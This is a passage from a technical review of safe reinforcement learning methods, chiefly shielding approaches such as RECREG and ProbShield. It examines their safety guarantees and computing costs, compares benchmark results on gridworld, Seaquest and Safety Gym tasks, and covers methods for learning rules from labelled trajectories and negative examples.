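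Value iteration, the standard method for computing $v$, starts at zero and approaches the true value from below, so stopping early would underestimate the risk. The guarantee requires an upper bound, and Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use versions of value iteration that provide one.

ProbShield has two drawbacks. It needs the exact transition probabilities, at least for the part of the environment that affects safety. It also complicates the agent's choices, because the agent has to set a budget for every possible outcome. With five outcomes and twenty budget levels for each, one action would have 3.2 million budget combinations, although many would break one of the two conditions.

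### A backup policy instead of a budget choice

RECREG, the method of Goodall and Belardinelli, trains a task policy to earn reward and a backup policy to avoid violations, both on the product MDP. At each step $t$, the task policy can propose any action. RECREG carries it out if the probability of ever breaking the rule, after taking this action and then following the backup policy, is below a threshold $\epsilon_t$. Otherwise the backup policy chooses the action.

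Suppose the medic rule applies on a floor without slips. The agent touched a bomb four steps ago and is three steps from a medic cell, where it must spend two steps by the ten-step deadline. It can still take one step away from the medic. It would then be four steps away at step 5, so it could arrive at step 9 and finish treatment at step 10. After that, RECREG would reject another step away or a pause, and the backup policy would lead the agent to the medic. RECREG would allow the same actions in the same cells if no treatment were due.

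An older method, Recovery RL, also has a task policy and a recovery policy, but it evaluates an action by the risk under the agent's actual future behavior. If the agent still behaves unsafely, harmless actions can look dangerous because of what it might do later. RECREG checks only whether the backup policy could still keep the agent safe, so it can allow more actions. Its task policy also learns from rejections, because each rejected action gets a value of zero. This discourages unsafe proposals only if rewards are never negative, as Goodall and Belardinelli assume in their proofs. In Media Streaming, where every reward is zero or negative, a rejected action would look at least as good as any other unless the program first shifted the rewards.

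The main safety theorem guarantees a violation probability of at most $\epsilon$, whatever the task policy proposes, under two conditions. The backup policy must have a violation probability below $\epsilon$ from every starting state, and the thresholds $\epsilon_0, \epsilon_1, \epsilon_2, \dots$ must add up to at most $\epsilon$.

As printed, this promise is too strong. Suppose $\epsilon$ is 5% and an episode has two steps, each with a threshold of 2.5%. In the first step every action carries a 4% risk, and afterwards the agent stands on firm ground. No action passes the first check, so the backup policy acts and runs the 4% risk. In the second step the task policy proposes a shortcut with a 2.4% risk, which passes. Both conditions of the theorem hold, but the total risk is

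$$0.04 + 0.96 \cdot 0.024 = 6.3\%.$$

The proof includes the thresholds from earlier steps but omits the risk from running the backup policy in those steps. This is easy to fix, because each action that passes the check raises the backup policy's risk by at most $\epsilon_t$, and the backup policy's own actions leave it unchanged on average. The guarantee therefore holds if the backup policy's starting risk plus the sum of all the thresholds is at most $\epsilon$. Under the paper's stated conditions, the violation probability stays below $2\epsilon$.

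Dividing the permitted risk evenly over the steps makes the shield very cautious. On Colour Bomb V2, a limit of 2.5% over 250 steps leaves 0.01% per step. Under the ban on bombs, a single step beside a bomb carries a 2.5% risk. Two cells away, the chance of two slips in a row is still about 0.06%, so the shield would take control from the task policy there too.

In practice, Goodall and Belardinelli keep a running budget. After each step, they subtract only the immediate risk of a violation, then adjust the budget to account for the agent having survived. This is less cautious, but the theorem doesn't cover it, because the budget can stay near $\epsilon$ for many steps, making the sum of the thresholds far larger than $\epsilon$.

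For example, an agent with a 5% risk budget might have an action that leads with equal probability to a ledge, where the backup policy has an 8% risk, or to a safe room. The average risk is 4%, so the action is allowed. It carries no immediate risk, so the budget remains 5% in both places. If the agent then takes up to 5% risk in the room, the total can approach 6.5%, which exceeds the budget. ProbShield chooses a separate budget for each outcome, so it would have to reserve 8% for the ledge, which leaves 2% for the room and keeps the total at 5%.

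### What each mode of RECREG has to know

The check requires an estimate of the risk under the backup policy, and RECREG has three ways to obtain one.

| Mode | What it knows at the start | How it estimates the risk | When the guarantee applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | All transition probabilities, but not the rewards | It computes the risk before training | From the first step |
| Model-based | The rule and the labels | It counts observed transitions and checks each proposed action on the resulting model | With high probability, after enough visits to every state and action |
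| Model-free | The rule and the labels | It learns the risk directly, much as Q-learning estimates rewards | Once the estimates have converged |

In the two learning modes, RECREG looks only a fixed number of steps ahead and assumes that this is far enough to reveal any unacceptable risk.

These modes partly answer the objection that shields need a model, but they give up the guarantee during early training. In the model-based mode, the required number of visits to each state and action is of the order

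$$\Big(\frac{H^*}{\epsilon'}\Big)^2\, |S|\, \ln\frac{|A|\,|S|}{\delta},$$

where $H^*$ is the lookahead, $\epsilon'$ the permitted error, $|A|$ the number of actions and $\delta$ the permitted chance of failure. For the medic rule on Colour Bomb V2, Goodall and Belardinelli use a lookahead of 12 steps and list an error of 0.0005. With 225 states, the formula gives about 130 billion visits even without the logarithm. The bound assumes that an action could lead to any state, although on this map it usually has at most five outcomes, so far fewer visits would probably be enough.

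Like a constrained learner, a shield that learns from the agent's experience needs the agent to try dangerous actions. In the model-free mode, risk estimates that start at zero would make every action look safe at first. On a real machine, only the exact mode can prevent the first violation, and it needs a correct model.

The image-based version simulates 512 continuations of each action it checks in its learned model and rejects the action if the estimated risk exceeds 1%. Over a Seaquest game of up to 27,000 steps, these per-step thresholds could add up to 270, but the theorem requires their sum to be at most $\epsilon$. The 1% threshold may work well in practice, but it gives no formal limit on the probability of a violation over a whole game.

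### Uncertain probabilities

A designer may know an environment's transition probabilities only roughly. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues address this case in their 2026 work on robust shielding. The usual approach to such uncertainty is to give each probability a range and plan for the worst case within it.

Suppose a designer knows only that the chance of a slip lies between 5% and 15%. A quarter of the slips beside a bomb land on it, so each step beside a bomb carries a risk between 1.25% and 3.75%. If the total risk may not exceed 5%, a shield that plans for the worst case permits one such step. It could safely permit two if the true chance of a slip were 10%, and four if it were 5%. The shield keeps the total risk within the limit throughout the range, but the designer's uncertainty makes the agent take longer detours.

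RECREG's model-based mode uses a simple version of the same idea. In the proof, the shield permits an action only if its estimated risk is at least $\epsilon'$ below the threshold, so that model error cannot cause it to permit an unsafe action. On Colour Bomb V2, dividing the risk evenly would give a threshold of 0.0001. Subtracting the listed error of 0.0005 would make the limit negative, so the shield would reject every action.

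### When a shield needs no memory

A memoryless shield decides which actions to permit from the current environment state alone. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, this is enough when the rule is an invariant and the current labels show which state the abstraction is in. The agent can then learn as if the environment had fewer actions. The demonstrations with MiniGridSafe, a set of grid worlds that accompanies a shielding tool from June 2026, use only rules that need no memory, so they do not test whether a shield can keep track of the past.

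For a history-dependent rule, a memoryless shield can permit only actions that are safe in every automaton state in which the agent might arrive. In the three-cell example, going left from J is safe only after a visit to B, so the shield must always forbid it. This keeps the agent safe but prevents it from ever earning the reward. In the patrol example, where the agent has to alternate between A and B, no action in J is safe both after a visit to A and after a visit to B, so no memoryless shield can enforce the rule.

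A shield may need memory to enforce a limit on the probability of breaking a rule, even if the rule is an invariant. For example, an agent with a 5% risk budget may be allowed to walk past a bomb twice but not three times, and its current cell doesn't show how many times it has done so. A memoryless shield must either forbid the step or risk permitting it too often. ProbShield keeps this memory as a single number, its budget.

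### The cost in computing time

RECREG's exact mode does its computation before training, and its model-free mode only looks up a number. The model-based mode checks every proposed action during training, either by calculating exactly with its current model or by simulating many paths. Goodall and Belardinelli measured how many steps per second each mode completes.

| Environment | Exact and model-free modes | Model-based, exact calculation | Model-based, 10,000 simulated paths |
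|---|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming | 2,600 | 1,300 | 90 |
| Bridge Crossing | 2,200 | 1,000 | 80 |
| Colour Bomb V2, third rule | 2,000 | 525 | 60 |
| Mini Pacman | 2,600 | 250 | 27 |

Simulation is much slower than exact calculation in all four environments, yet Goodall and Belardinelli list it in their settings for the model-based mode. At the speeds in the table, a million training steps on Colour Bomb V2 take about 8 minutes in the model-free mode, 32 minutes with exact calculation and 4.6 hours with simulation. On Mini Pacman, simulation takes more than 10 hours.

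Exact calculation has to cover the whole product, so it slows down most on Mini Pacman, with its 8,124 states. Simulation time depends more on the length of each path, which ranges from 4 or 5 steps in the first two environments to 20 in Mini Pacman. Simulation could therefore become faster than exact calculation in much larger environments with short lookaheads.

Most of this computation can be avoided after training. Once the model and the backup policy are fixed, a program can compute the risk of every action in every product state and store the results in a table. For Mini Pacman, with two automaton states and five actions, the table has about 81,000 entries. The image-based version has too many possible states for such a table, so it has to simulate continuations at every step. Goodall and Belardinelli report that it runs at roughly half the speed of the same agent without a shield.

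## What do head-to-head comparisons show?

Goodall and Belardinelli published the broadest comparison on these maps, testing RECREG against seven other learning methods. They trained each method ten times on each of nine pairs of environment and rule, only three of which have a history-dependent rule. The scores are averages over the last 100 training episodes of each run.

The methods compared include plain Q-learning (which ignores the rule), Q-learning with a fixed penalty, LCRL, PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. TRPO-Lagrangian adds a multiplier to trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), which, like CPO, keeps each new policy close to the previous one. The safe exploration mask (SEM) learns two extra tables from violations and, according to MASA-Safe-RL's *SEM*, uses them to adjust the agent's preferences among actions.

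### Did every agent see the automaton's state?

The methods based on Q-learning almost certainly had access to the automaton's state. MASA-Safe-RL's *Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) Safety Constraint* describes the wrapper that adds this state to the observation, and in MASA-Safe-RL's *Tabular Safe RL Baselines* all five tabular algorithms, including RECREG, train on the same wrappers. The Q-learning methods also learn from counterfactual experience. According to MASA-Safe-RL's *Q Learning*, even plain Q-learning updates its estimates for every automaton state after each move.

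It is less clear whether the PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO agents saw the automaton's state. Goodall and Belardinelli adapted all three methods to the grids, taking PPO-Lagrangian and CPO from a separate library, OmniSafe. They do not say whether the agents saw the state, and part of the code for the runs is private. If the agents trained in the wrapped environments, they did see it. But these methods cannot use counterfactual experience in their standard form, so the agents had less to learn from than the Q-learners.

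An agent without the automaton's state can obey all three bomb rules by avoiding bombs. On Colour Bomb V2, none of the three methods earned noticeably more reward under the medic rule than under the plain ban on bombs, so their scores do not show that they used memory.

### The scores on the Colour Bomb maps

Each table entry gives the safety probability followed by the average return. The staying rule requires an agent that enters a bomb cell to stay there for one more step. On the 9×9 map, the return cannot exceed 1. On V2, the return is the number of goals the agent reaches in an episode, although Goodall and Belardinelli label these figures "normalized". The table omits CPO's result for the staying rule on V2.

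| Method | 9×9 map, staying rule | V2, ban on bombs | V2, staying rule | V2, medic rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 7.6 ± 0.7%; 1.000 | 0.0%; 32.7 | 0.0%; 32.7 | 0.0%; 32.7 |
| Fixed penalty | 99.6 ± 0.2%; 0.996 | 87.7 ± 4.8%; 20.5 | 94.9 ± 3.9%; 22.7 | 94.7 ± 1.3%; 22.4 |
| LCRL | 94.5 ± 0.8%; 0.991 | 53.8 ± 3.5%; 25.5 | 41.2 ± 2.1%; 17.5 | 50.4 ± 1.6%; 17.1 |
| SEM | 19.8 ± 16.7%; 0.960 | 1.4 ± 2.2%; 14.3 | 2.5 ± 3.0%; 15.0 | 2.2 ± 3.0%; 14.8 |
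| CPO | 96.3 ± 1.0%; 1.000 | 97.8 ± 1.9%; 20.9 | | 97.4 ± 2.1%; 11.3 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 94.5 ± 0.5%; 1.000 | 93.8 ± 3.8%; 21.4 | 94.2 ± 6.2%; 22.7 | 96.8 ± 2.1%; 19.1 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 96.1 ± 1.7%; 1.000 | 97.5 ± 1.3%; 21.3 | 85.3 ± 7.5%; 23.3 | 97.9 ± 1.5%; 21.3 |
| RECREG, model-free | 99.6 ± 0.4%; 0.935 | 98.0 ± 0.7%; 21.4 | 97.8 ± 0.7%; 22.0 | 97.9 ± 0.6%; 26.5 |
| RECREG, model-based | 99.3 ± 0.5%; 0.885 | 98.6 ± 0.4%; 18.5 | 96.7 ± 0.5%; 24.9 | 99.6 ± 0.3%; 23.2 |

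The ± figures that Goodall and Belardinelli call standard errors are probably 95% margins, because some are too large to be standard errors. Under the ban on bombs on the 9×9 map, model-free RECREG had an average return of 0.911 ± 0.174. Since no run can average more than 1, the standard error cannot exceed 0.089, the shortfall from 1. Multiplying 0.089 by 1.96, the usual factor for a 95% margin, gives 0.174. This margin also implies that nine runs reached a goal in practically every episode and the tenth in only about 11%.

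The same pattern explains most of model-free RECREG's shortfall under the staying rule on that map. One run reached a goal in about a third of its episodes, while the others almost always reached one. CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian always reached a goal and met the 95% safety target, so they beat RECREG on the smaller map by Goodall and Belardinelli's own criterion.

Reward and safety conflict strongly on V2. Plain Q-learning reached almost 33 goals per episode but broke each of the three rules in every episode. Its figures are identical under all three rules, which could happen even if it observed the automaton. Its reward does not depend on the automaton's state, so counterfactual updates would give the same values in every automaton state and lead to the same behavior.

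The fixed-penalty agent was safe on the 9×9 map but not on V2, although the penalty was 10 on both. An episode on the smaller map offers a reward of at most 1, so the penalty for a single violation is ten times the reward for reaching the goal. On V2, an agent that uses bombs freely can earn more than 30. As MASA-Safe-RL's *Q Learning Lambda* explains, the program also stops counting future reward after a violation, but this was not enough to keep the agent safe on V2. A larger penalty might have been enough, so the result is evidence against using the same penalty on both maps, not against fixed penalties in general.

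The Lagrangian methods may also have used a nearly fixed penalty. Their multiplier started at 10 or 100 and had a step size of 0.01. If it changes once per batch of 2,048 steps, by at most about 0.01 each time, it takes around 1,000 updates, or two million training steps, to fall from 10 to 0. An agent that was already safe enough would have faced a high penalty for most of its training.

### Two weak baselines

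LCRL's results depend on the value it assigns to a violation. According to MASA-Safe-RL's *LCRL*, this value is $r_{\min}/(1-\gamma)$, and the program ignores any reward that would have followed the violation. Goodall and Belardinelli do not list $r_{\min}$ among their settings. If $r_{\min}$ was 0, the agent's only penalty for a violation was losing the reward it could still have earned.

The scores on Mini Pacman fit this explanation, since the agent has no reward left to lose once it has the food. LCRL fetched the food in 98.9% of episodes and met the ghost in 60.4%, the same as plain Q-learning. A MASA-Safe-RL tutorial sets $r_{\min}$ to −1. With that setting and a discount factor of 0.99, each violation would count as −100, and LCRL might have scored quite differently.

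SEM did even worse, with a safety probability of about 2% on V2. It was perfectly safe only in Media Streaming, where it earned −40 in 40 steps. An agent that always chooses "fast" gets the same return without knowing anything about the buffer. Such extreme scores probably reflect the settings or the adaptation to these environments more than the idea behind the method. Beating LCRL and SEM is therefore only weak evidence for RECREG.

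### What changes with the safety target

Goodall and Belardinelli give two conflicting safety targets for V2, 99% in the results tables and 97.5% in the appendix. The next table checks the scores above against both targets, using the figures as printed.

| Rule on V2 | Methods that reach 99% | Methods that reach 97.5% | Highest return among those that reach 97.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on bombs | None | Both modes of RECREG, CPO, TRPO-Lagrangian | Model-free RECREG, 21.4 |
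| Staying rule | None of those listed | Model-free RECREG | Model-free RECREG, 22.0 |
| Medic rule | Model-based RECREG | Both modes of RECREG, TRPO-Lagrangian | Model-free RECREG, 26.5 |

Under the medic rule, model-based RECREG scores the most goals (23.2) among methods that meet a 99% target. If the target is lowered to 97.5%, model-free RECREG scores the most, with 26.5. TRPO-Lagrangian meets only the 97.5% target, and CPO falls short of it by 0.1 percentage points.

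The choice also affects how well the results support the paper's main claim. Goodall and Belardinelli write that both modes of RECREG consistently achieve the desired safety probability and meet the theoretical limit in almost all cases. On V2 with a 99% target, each mode meets the target in only five of the nine environment-rule pairs. With a 97.5% target, the model-free mode meets it in eight and the model-based mode in six.

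The agents probably trained with the 97.5% target. The appendix lists a cost limit of 0.025 for PPO-Lagrangian and CPO on V2. For Recovery RL, the older method with a separate recovery policy, it lists a risk limit per step. In five of the six environments, this limit equals the total permitted risk divided by the episode length. On V2 it is 0.0001, which adds up to 2.5% over 250 steps. If these were the settings, the results tables use a stricter limit than the one the agents trained with.

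Some margins are too wide to show whether a method meets either target. TRPO-Lagrangian's 97.9 ± 1.5% and CPO's 97.4 ± 2.1% under the medic rule are consistent with true values of both 97.5% and 99%. Model-free RECREG is clearly below 99%, but it exceeds 97.5% by less than its margin. Only the model-based mode is clearly above both targets.

### Are the history-dependent rules harder?

On V2, avoiding bombs satisfies all three rules. Any policy is therefore at least as safe under the staying rule or the medic rule as under the ban, and the highest reward an agent can earn within the safety target is at least as high. If a method does worse under one of these history-dependent rules than under the ban, it has failed to learn a better policy that was available.

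Most methods that use counterfactual experience did better under the looser medic rule. Model-free RECREG rose from 21.4 goals under the ban to 26.5, with almost the same safety probability. The model-based mode and the fixed-penalty agent improved in both reward and safety. SEM hardly changed, and LCRL's return fell from 25.5 to 17.1.

The three methods without counterfactual experience did not benefit. TRPO-Lagrangian stayed at 21.3, PPO-Lagrangian fell from 21.4 to 19.1, and CPO fell from 20.9 to 11.3. CPO would have earned almost twice as much by reusing the policy it learned under the ban on bombs and ignoring the medics. CPO's average has a margin of 5.2, so some runs probably did much better than others.

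Counterfactual experience could plausibly explain the difference, because without it an agent can practise the ten-step countdown only by touching bombs. However, the methods differ in many other ways, so the comparison does not isolate this effect.

The size of the automaton does not predict the safety scores. TRPO-Lagrangian was safe in 85.3% of episodes under the staying rule, which has four automaton states, and in 97.9% under the medic rule, which has 22. For model-based RECREG, the figures were 96.7% and 99.6%. This may be because a single slip on the slippery floor can break the staying rule, while the medic rule gives the agent several steps to recover.

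An invariant was the hardest rule for the learning methods. None of them reached the 99% target in Mini Pacman. Model-based RECREG came closest with 98.4%, but fetched the food in only 6% of episodes.

The three constrained learners also had trouble with an invariant in the first Bridge Crossing map, but for a different reason. They avoided lava in 94% to 98% of episodes, and CPO and PPO-Lagrangian met the 95% safety target, but all three had an average return of 0.000, so they almost never reached a goal. Model-free RECREG and the fixed-penalty agent reached a goal in 99.8% of episodes.

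### Two shields with a complete model

Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG's exact mode with ProbShield. Each cell again gives the safety probability and the average return.

| Environment and target | RECREG, exact | ProbShield |
|---|---|---|
| Media Streaming, 96% | 95.1 ± 0.9%; −21.4 | 99.0 ± 0.5%; −26.0 |
| Bridge Crossing, 95% | 100.0%; 1.000 | 97.8 ± 1.1%; 0.933 |
| Colour Bomb V2 with the medic rule, 99% | 99.7 ± 0.2%; 26.3 | 98.5 ± 0.6%; 19.0 |
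| Mini Pacman, 99% | 99.7 ± 0.2%; 0.995 | 99.3 ± 0.3%; 0.966 |

RECREG earned more in all four environments. Goodall and Belardinelli attribute this to ProbShield's more complicated choice of actions.

The learning algorithm may matter as much. ProbShield used PPO in this experiment, while RECREG used Q-learning with counterfactual experience. Under the medic rule, PPO-Lagrangian earned 19.1 without a shield, almost the same as ProbShield's 19.0, which suggests that PPO is the bottleneck. ProbShield works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, as Hamel-De le Court and colleagues point out, so training the same learner with both shields would separate the two explanations.

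In Media Streaming, the two shields may also have had different safety limits. The only violation limit listed for ProbShield is 1%, while RECREG was allowed up to 4% in that environment, where a stricter limit lowers the return. A difference in limits cannot explain the results in the other three environments, because RECREG earned more than ProbShield there even with a violation probability below 1%.

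In Media Streaming, RECREG had violations in 4.9% of episodes, slightly above its 4% target. The excess could be due to chance. If these runs used the running risk budget, which the safety theorem does not cover, the shield could also have allowed it.

On the slippery floor under the medic rule, the exact mode reached 26.3 goals per episode and was safe 99.7% of the time, so the 99% target was attainable even though the other methods missed it. Knowing the transition probabilities made an even larger difference in Mini Pacman, where the exact mode fetched the food in 99.5% of episodes and also met its target.

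### Seaquest

For Seaquest, Goodall and Belardinelli trained each agent with five random seeds. Four of the agents use DreamerV3: one without a constraint, one with an augmented Lagrangian (a multiplier combined with an additional penalty), and two with shields. The shields are RECREG and approximate model-based shielding (AMBS), their earlier method, which also simulates the future in a learned model. The appendix adds PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

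Under the carrying rule, the submarine may surface only with a diver and must maintain its oxygen supply and avoid enemies. Under the deadline rule, it must surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. Violation rates are per 10,000 steps.

| Agent | Carrying rule: return | Carrying rule: violations | Deadline rule: return | Deadline rule: violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, no constraint | 2,440 ± 400 | 5.30 ± 0.66 | 2,440 ± 400 | 17.9 ± 5.8 |
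| Augmented Lagrangian | 706 ± 162 | 9.83 ± 1.39 | 580 ± 54 | 1.86 ± 0.89 |
| AMBS | 2,350 ± 340 | 4.20 ± 0.22 | 2,480 ± 483 | 2.00 ± 0.77 |
| RECREG | 3,140 ± 326 | 4.43 ± 0.19 | 2,700 ± 364 | 2.52 ± 0.67 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 506 ± 8 | 25.6 ± 0.5 | 79.6 ± 10.5 | 16.8 ± 2.2 |
| CPO | 543 ± 47 | 23.9 ± 2.0 | 342 ± 17 | 22.0 ± 4.5 |

How often an agent breaks the carrying rule mostly depends on how well it plays, because an agent that plays badly runs into enemies and runs out of oxygen whether or not it has a constraint. The unconstrained agent broke the rule about half as often as the agent with the augmented Lagrangian, and about a fifth as often as the PPO-Lagrangian and CPO agents.

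The deadline rule is the better test because the unconstrained agent often broke it. RECREG reduced violations by 86% and AMBS by 89%, without a loss of reward. The augmented Lagrangian agent broke the rule least often but earned less than a quarter of the unconstrained agent's return. It may have complied by picking up few divers, but readers can't tell this from either number.

RECREG's advantage over AMBS is uncertain. Under the deadline rule, its return was 220 points higher, well within the variation between runs, and it had slightly more violations. Under the carrying rule, its return was 790 points higher. If the ± figures are standard errors, as the appendix states, this difference is only about 1.7 times its standard error. If they are 95% margins, as in the grid results, the lead is clear.

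RECREG also earned more than the unconstrained agent under both rules. A constraint cannot raise the highest achievable reward, so the unconstrained agent must have been playing below its best. With longer training, RECREG could therefore earn less than the unconstrained agent. The deadline rule should lower the highest achievable reward, because it conflicts with the six-diver bonus.

The cost limit may never have affected the training of PPO-Lagrangian and CPO. Both used a limit of 1.0 and a cost discount of 0.95. If the limit applied to discounted cost and each violation added a cost of 1, even 25 violations per 10,000 steps would give a discounted cost of only about 0.05, far below the limit.

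The results on Safety Gym, where every rule is an invariant, show a much clearer price for safety.

| Task | No constraint: return; violation rate | Augmented Lagrangian | AMBS | RECREG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 22.2; 5.6% | 19.1; 1.1% | 16.7; 0.4% | 17.3; 0.5% |
| PointGoal2 | 20.6; 18.8% | 12.7; 3.4% | 6.4; 1.3% | 7.9; 2.1% |
| CarGoal1 | 17.4; 8.4% | 11.2; 4.4% | 7.3; 0.6% | 7.6; 0.4% |

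RECREG reduced violations by about 90% or more in each task, but return fell by 22% in PointGoal1 and by more than half in the other two. In these experiments, an invariant that obstructs the agent's path to its goals reduced reward more than a 30-step deadline in Seaquest did. Goodall and Belardinelli describe RECREG and AMBS as almost inseparable on Safety Gym.

### Has anyone else run these tests?

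No team outside the group that developed RECREG appears to have published a comparison on the Colour Bomb maps. RECREG has two authors, who also co-wrote ProbShield and helped to write MASA-Safe-RL, which FMAI Lab, a research group at Imperial College London, lists among its tools. They therefore had reason to want ProbShield and AMBS to perform well too, but no comparable interest in tuning CPO or LCRL.

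The most important missing results are those for Recovery RL. Goodall and Belardinelli call it the conceptually closest baseline and list its settings for every grid, but their results tables contain no scores for it. Without those scores, the comparison cannot show whether RECREG's main change, judging actions by what the backup policy could still do, improves on the older method.

The closest outside evidence, the bomb-grid experiment by Alshiekh and colleagues, supports shielding in general, but its map, rules and shield all differ from those in RECREG.

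An outside team could easily repeat the grid experiments, since the environments are public and Goodall and Belardinelli report that a run takes between several minutes and several hours. The team could train PPO-Lagrangian, TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO on the medic rule with and without the automaton's state in the observation, to test whether these constrained learners use that state at all.

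## How can an agent learn a rule it is shown only through labels, examples or sentences?

The constrained agents in these comparisons trained with a rule already written as an automaton or a formula, but often nobody can supply one. A nurse may recognise that a robot's trip through the ward was unsafe without being able to list the conditions that made it unsafe, and someone who knows the rule may only be able to state it in ordinary words. The agent then has to infer what the rule forbids and which past events to remember.

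Researchers have tried to teach agents rules through labelled trajectories, negative examples, demonstrations and sentences. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions in all or part of an episode.

### Labels for whole trajectories

Low and Kumar train a safety model on recorded trajectories, each with a single label, "safe" or "unsafe". The label does not show at which step the agent went wrong, so the model has to work this out. It is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a compact kind of recurrent network, which reads the trajectory step by step and keeps a summary $h_t$ of what came before. At each step it outputs $p_t$, the estimated probability that action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ is safe given that summary. The estimated probability that the whole trajectory is safe is the product of these numbers, or in logarithms

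$$\log P(\text{safe}) = \sum_t \log p_t.$$

A single step with a low $p_t$ is enough to give the whole trajectory a low product. If $p_t$ is 0.999 at 99 steps and 0.01 at one, the product is about 0.009. Training adjusts the network until the products match the labels, and a low $p_t$ then marks a step that the network classifies as a violation.

A label for a whole trajectory constrains only the product over its steps, so the network could attribute a violation to the wrong step and still classify the trajectory correctly. Low and Kumar therefore also label shorter segments of each trajectory. If the first 39 steps are labeled safe and the first 40 are labeled unsafe, the network has to attribute the violation to step 40.

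Low and Kumar's definition of safety requires every segment of a safe trajectory to be safe as well. Rules based on counts, sliding windows, triggers and deadlines meet this condition, but precedence rules do not. Under "do not enter A before B", an agent that visits B and then A is safe. A segment that begins after the visit to B contains only the visit to A, so it looks the same as a violation at the start of an episode. If the segment is labelled safe because the full trajectory was safe, the network gets opposite labels for identical movements. None of their tasks has a precedence rule.

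After training, the safety model replaces the rule automaton. The policy receives $h_t$ along with the environment's state, much as an agent in the product MDP receives the automaton's state. A low $p_t$ acts as a cost.

### An automatic multiplier

Low and Kumar's agent, SafeSAC-H, extends soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard learning method for continuous actions. It should obey the rule in at least 90% of episodes. Its Lagrangian multiplier rises as long as the agent fails the condition

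$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \log p_t\Big] \ge \log 0.9.$$

This is stricter than requiring an average predicted probability of 90%, because the logarithm falls steeply as the probability approaches zero. Suppose the model gives 95% of episodes a probability of 1 of being safe and the other 5% a probability of 0.01. The average probability is 95%, but the average logarithm is $0.05 \cdot \ln 0.01 = -0.23$, which is below the threshold of $\ln 0.9 = -0.105$. The agent would pass only if at most 2.3% of its episodes had a probability of 0.01. If the model gave those episodes a probability of one in a million instead, the limit would be 0.8%. The number of violations the agent may commit therefore depends on how confident the model is that they are violations.

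The stricter condition was necessary in the experiments, where a variant that instead used the average probability to adjust its multiplier missed the 90% target in every task. Low and Kumar conclude that the variant set the multiplier too low. The stricter condition may also help by leaving a margin for the model's mistakes.

Anyone who rebuilds the method should check whether the code uses $\log p_t$ or $p_t$. The formulas add up $\log p_t$, but the printed pseudocode trains the agent's safety estimate on $p_t$ itself. With $p_t$, the penalty for a step with $p_t = 0.01$, compared with a safe step, would be 0.99 instead of 4.6.

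### Nine control tasks

The tasks use simulated robots and two planning problems.

| Task | Reward | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Walker2D | Moving forward fast | Average speed over the last 50 steps stays below a threshold |
| Hopper | Moving forward fast | Moving average of vertical velocity stays below a threshold |
| HalfCheetah | Moving forward fast | Moving average of forward velocity stays below a threshold |
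| Ball-Circle, Car-Circle | Circling fast | Outside the safety zone for no more than 15% of the past 20 steps |
| Ball-Run, Car-Run | Running forward fast | The same zone rule, and a speed limit |
| Navigation | Approaching a goal | No more than one step in a danger zone per episode |
| Air-Conditioning | Keeping rooms at the right temperature | The server room is never too hot for two steps in a row |

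For the zone rule, whose smallest automaton has more than a thousand states, the network has to learn a substitute from examples.

For each task, Low and Kumar collected about 400,000 trajectories from an unconstrained SAC agent as it learned, and labelled them with a script. The safety model classified 97% to 99% correctly. They then trained each agent with ten random seeds and tested it on 100 episodes at regular intervals. They used the true rule to judge whether each episode was safe, so an agent could not score well just by exploiting the safety model's errors.

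In the learning curves, SafeSAC-H settled on safe policies with good rewards. The unconstrained agent earned more but soon became unsafe. In Walker2D and Hopper, however, SafeSAC-H earned more than the unconstrained agent during the first 200,000 steps because it could also learn from the recorded trajectories.

To test the value of memory, Low and Kumar removed $h_t$ from the policy and from its estimates of reward and safety. This variant did worse in Walker2D, Hopper and Car-Circle but performed decently in almost all tasks. This is not surprising for the rules about average speed, because an agent can obey them by always moving a little below the threshold. The variant also still learned from the values of $p_t$, which came from a model with memory.

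The experiments do not show whether people could provide the labels. Low and Kumar argue that people can recognise an unsafe pattern more easily than they can demonstrate good behaviour, but at ten seconds each, labelling 400,000 trajectories would take about 1,100 hours per task. The labels instead came from a script that already contained the rule, and a program could have used that rule to monitor the agent directly. The results show that a network can recover a known rule from a very large number of labels. A test with a few hundred human labels would be closer to the situation that motivates the method.

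### Negative examples

*Autonomous Learning from Success and Failure* (Zhang, Wurzberger and colleagues, 2025; not the team behind PPO-LTL) trains an agent to reach goals without any reward. It builds on goal-conditioned supervised learning, which relabels a place the agent reached as its intended goal, as in hindsight experience replay, and then trains the agent to imitate the actions that led there. The weakness of this method is that it treats every failure as a success at reaching some other goal.

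The GCSL-NF method also uses the same episode as a negative example for the original goal. A second network estimates whether two states are only a few steps apart. If the agent ended far from the original goal, training lowers the agent's estimate that those actions lead to that goal.

The history-dependent test takes place in a square divided into 4×4 cells. The agent starts in the bottom-left or top-right corner and must reach the opposite one. On the way to the top right it must visit the top-left corner, and on the way back it must visit the bottom-right corner. Each episode lasts 100 steps.

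The agent doesn't have to infer this rule from scratch, because a program checks finished trajectories and parts of them. If part of a trajectory goes from one corner to the other without passing through the required waypoint, the program removes it from the examples the agent imitates. If the whole trajectory breaks the rule, every action in it becomes a negative example for the original goal.

Zhang and colleagues compare GCSL-NF with two reward-based learners, HER DQN and HER A2C. Both use hindsight experience replay and receive a penalty on every step of a trajectory that breaks the rule. After 150,000 training episodes, each agent made 2,000 test trips with each of five random seeds. GCSL-NF learned to take the required routes more reliably than the baselines, which did not solve the task dependably.

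The agent needs no memory for this task, even though the rule depends on history. It sees its position and its goal. If the goal is at the top right, it can go up along the left edge and then right along the top, and it never has to take two different actions at the same place.

The rule may not make the trip longer. In the paper's other point-mass tasks, the agent moves up, down, left or right by 0.05. If it moves the same way here, the trip between the centres of the two corners takes 60 steps whether the agent follows a staircase along the diagonal or goes through the waypoint.

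HER DQN, however, receives a reward at each step equal to minus the straight-line distance to the goal. These rewards add up to about −64 on the staircase and −74 through the waypoint, so they favour the staircase, which is the forbidden route. GCSL-NF has no such bias. The penalty might outweigh the difference for HER DQN, but the description of the experiment does not give its size.

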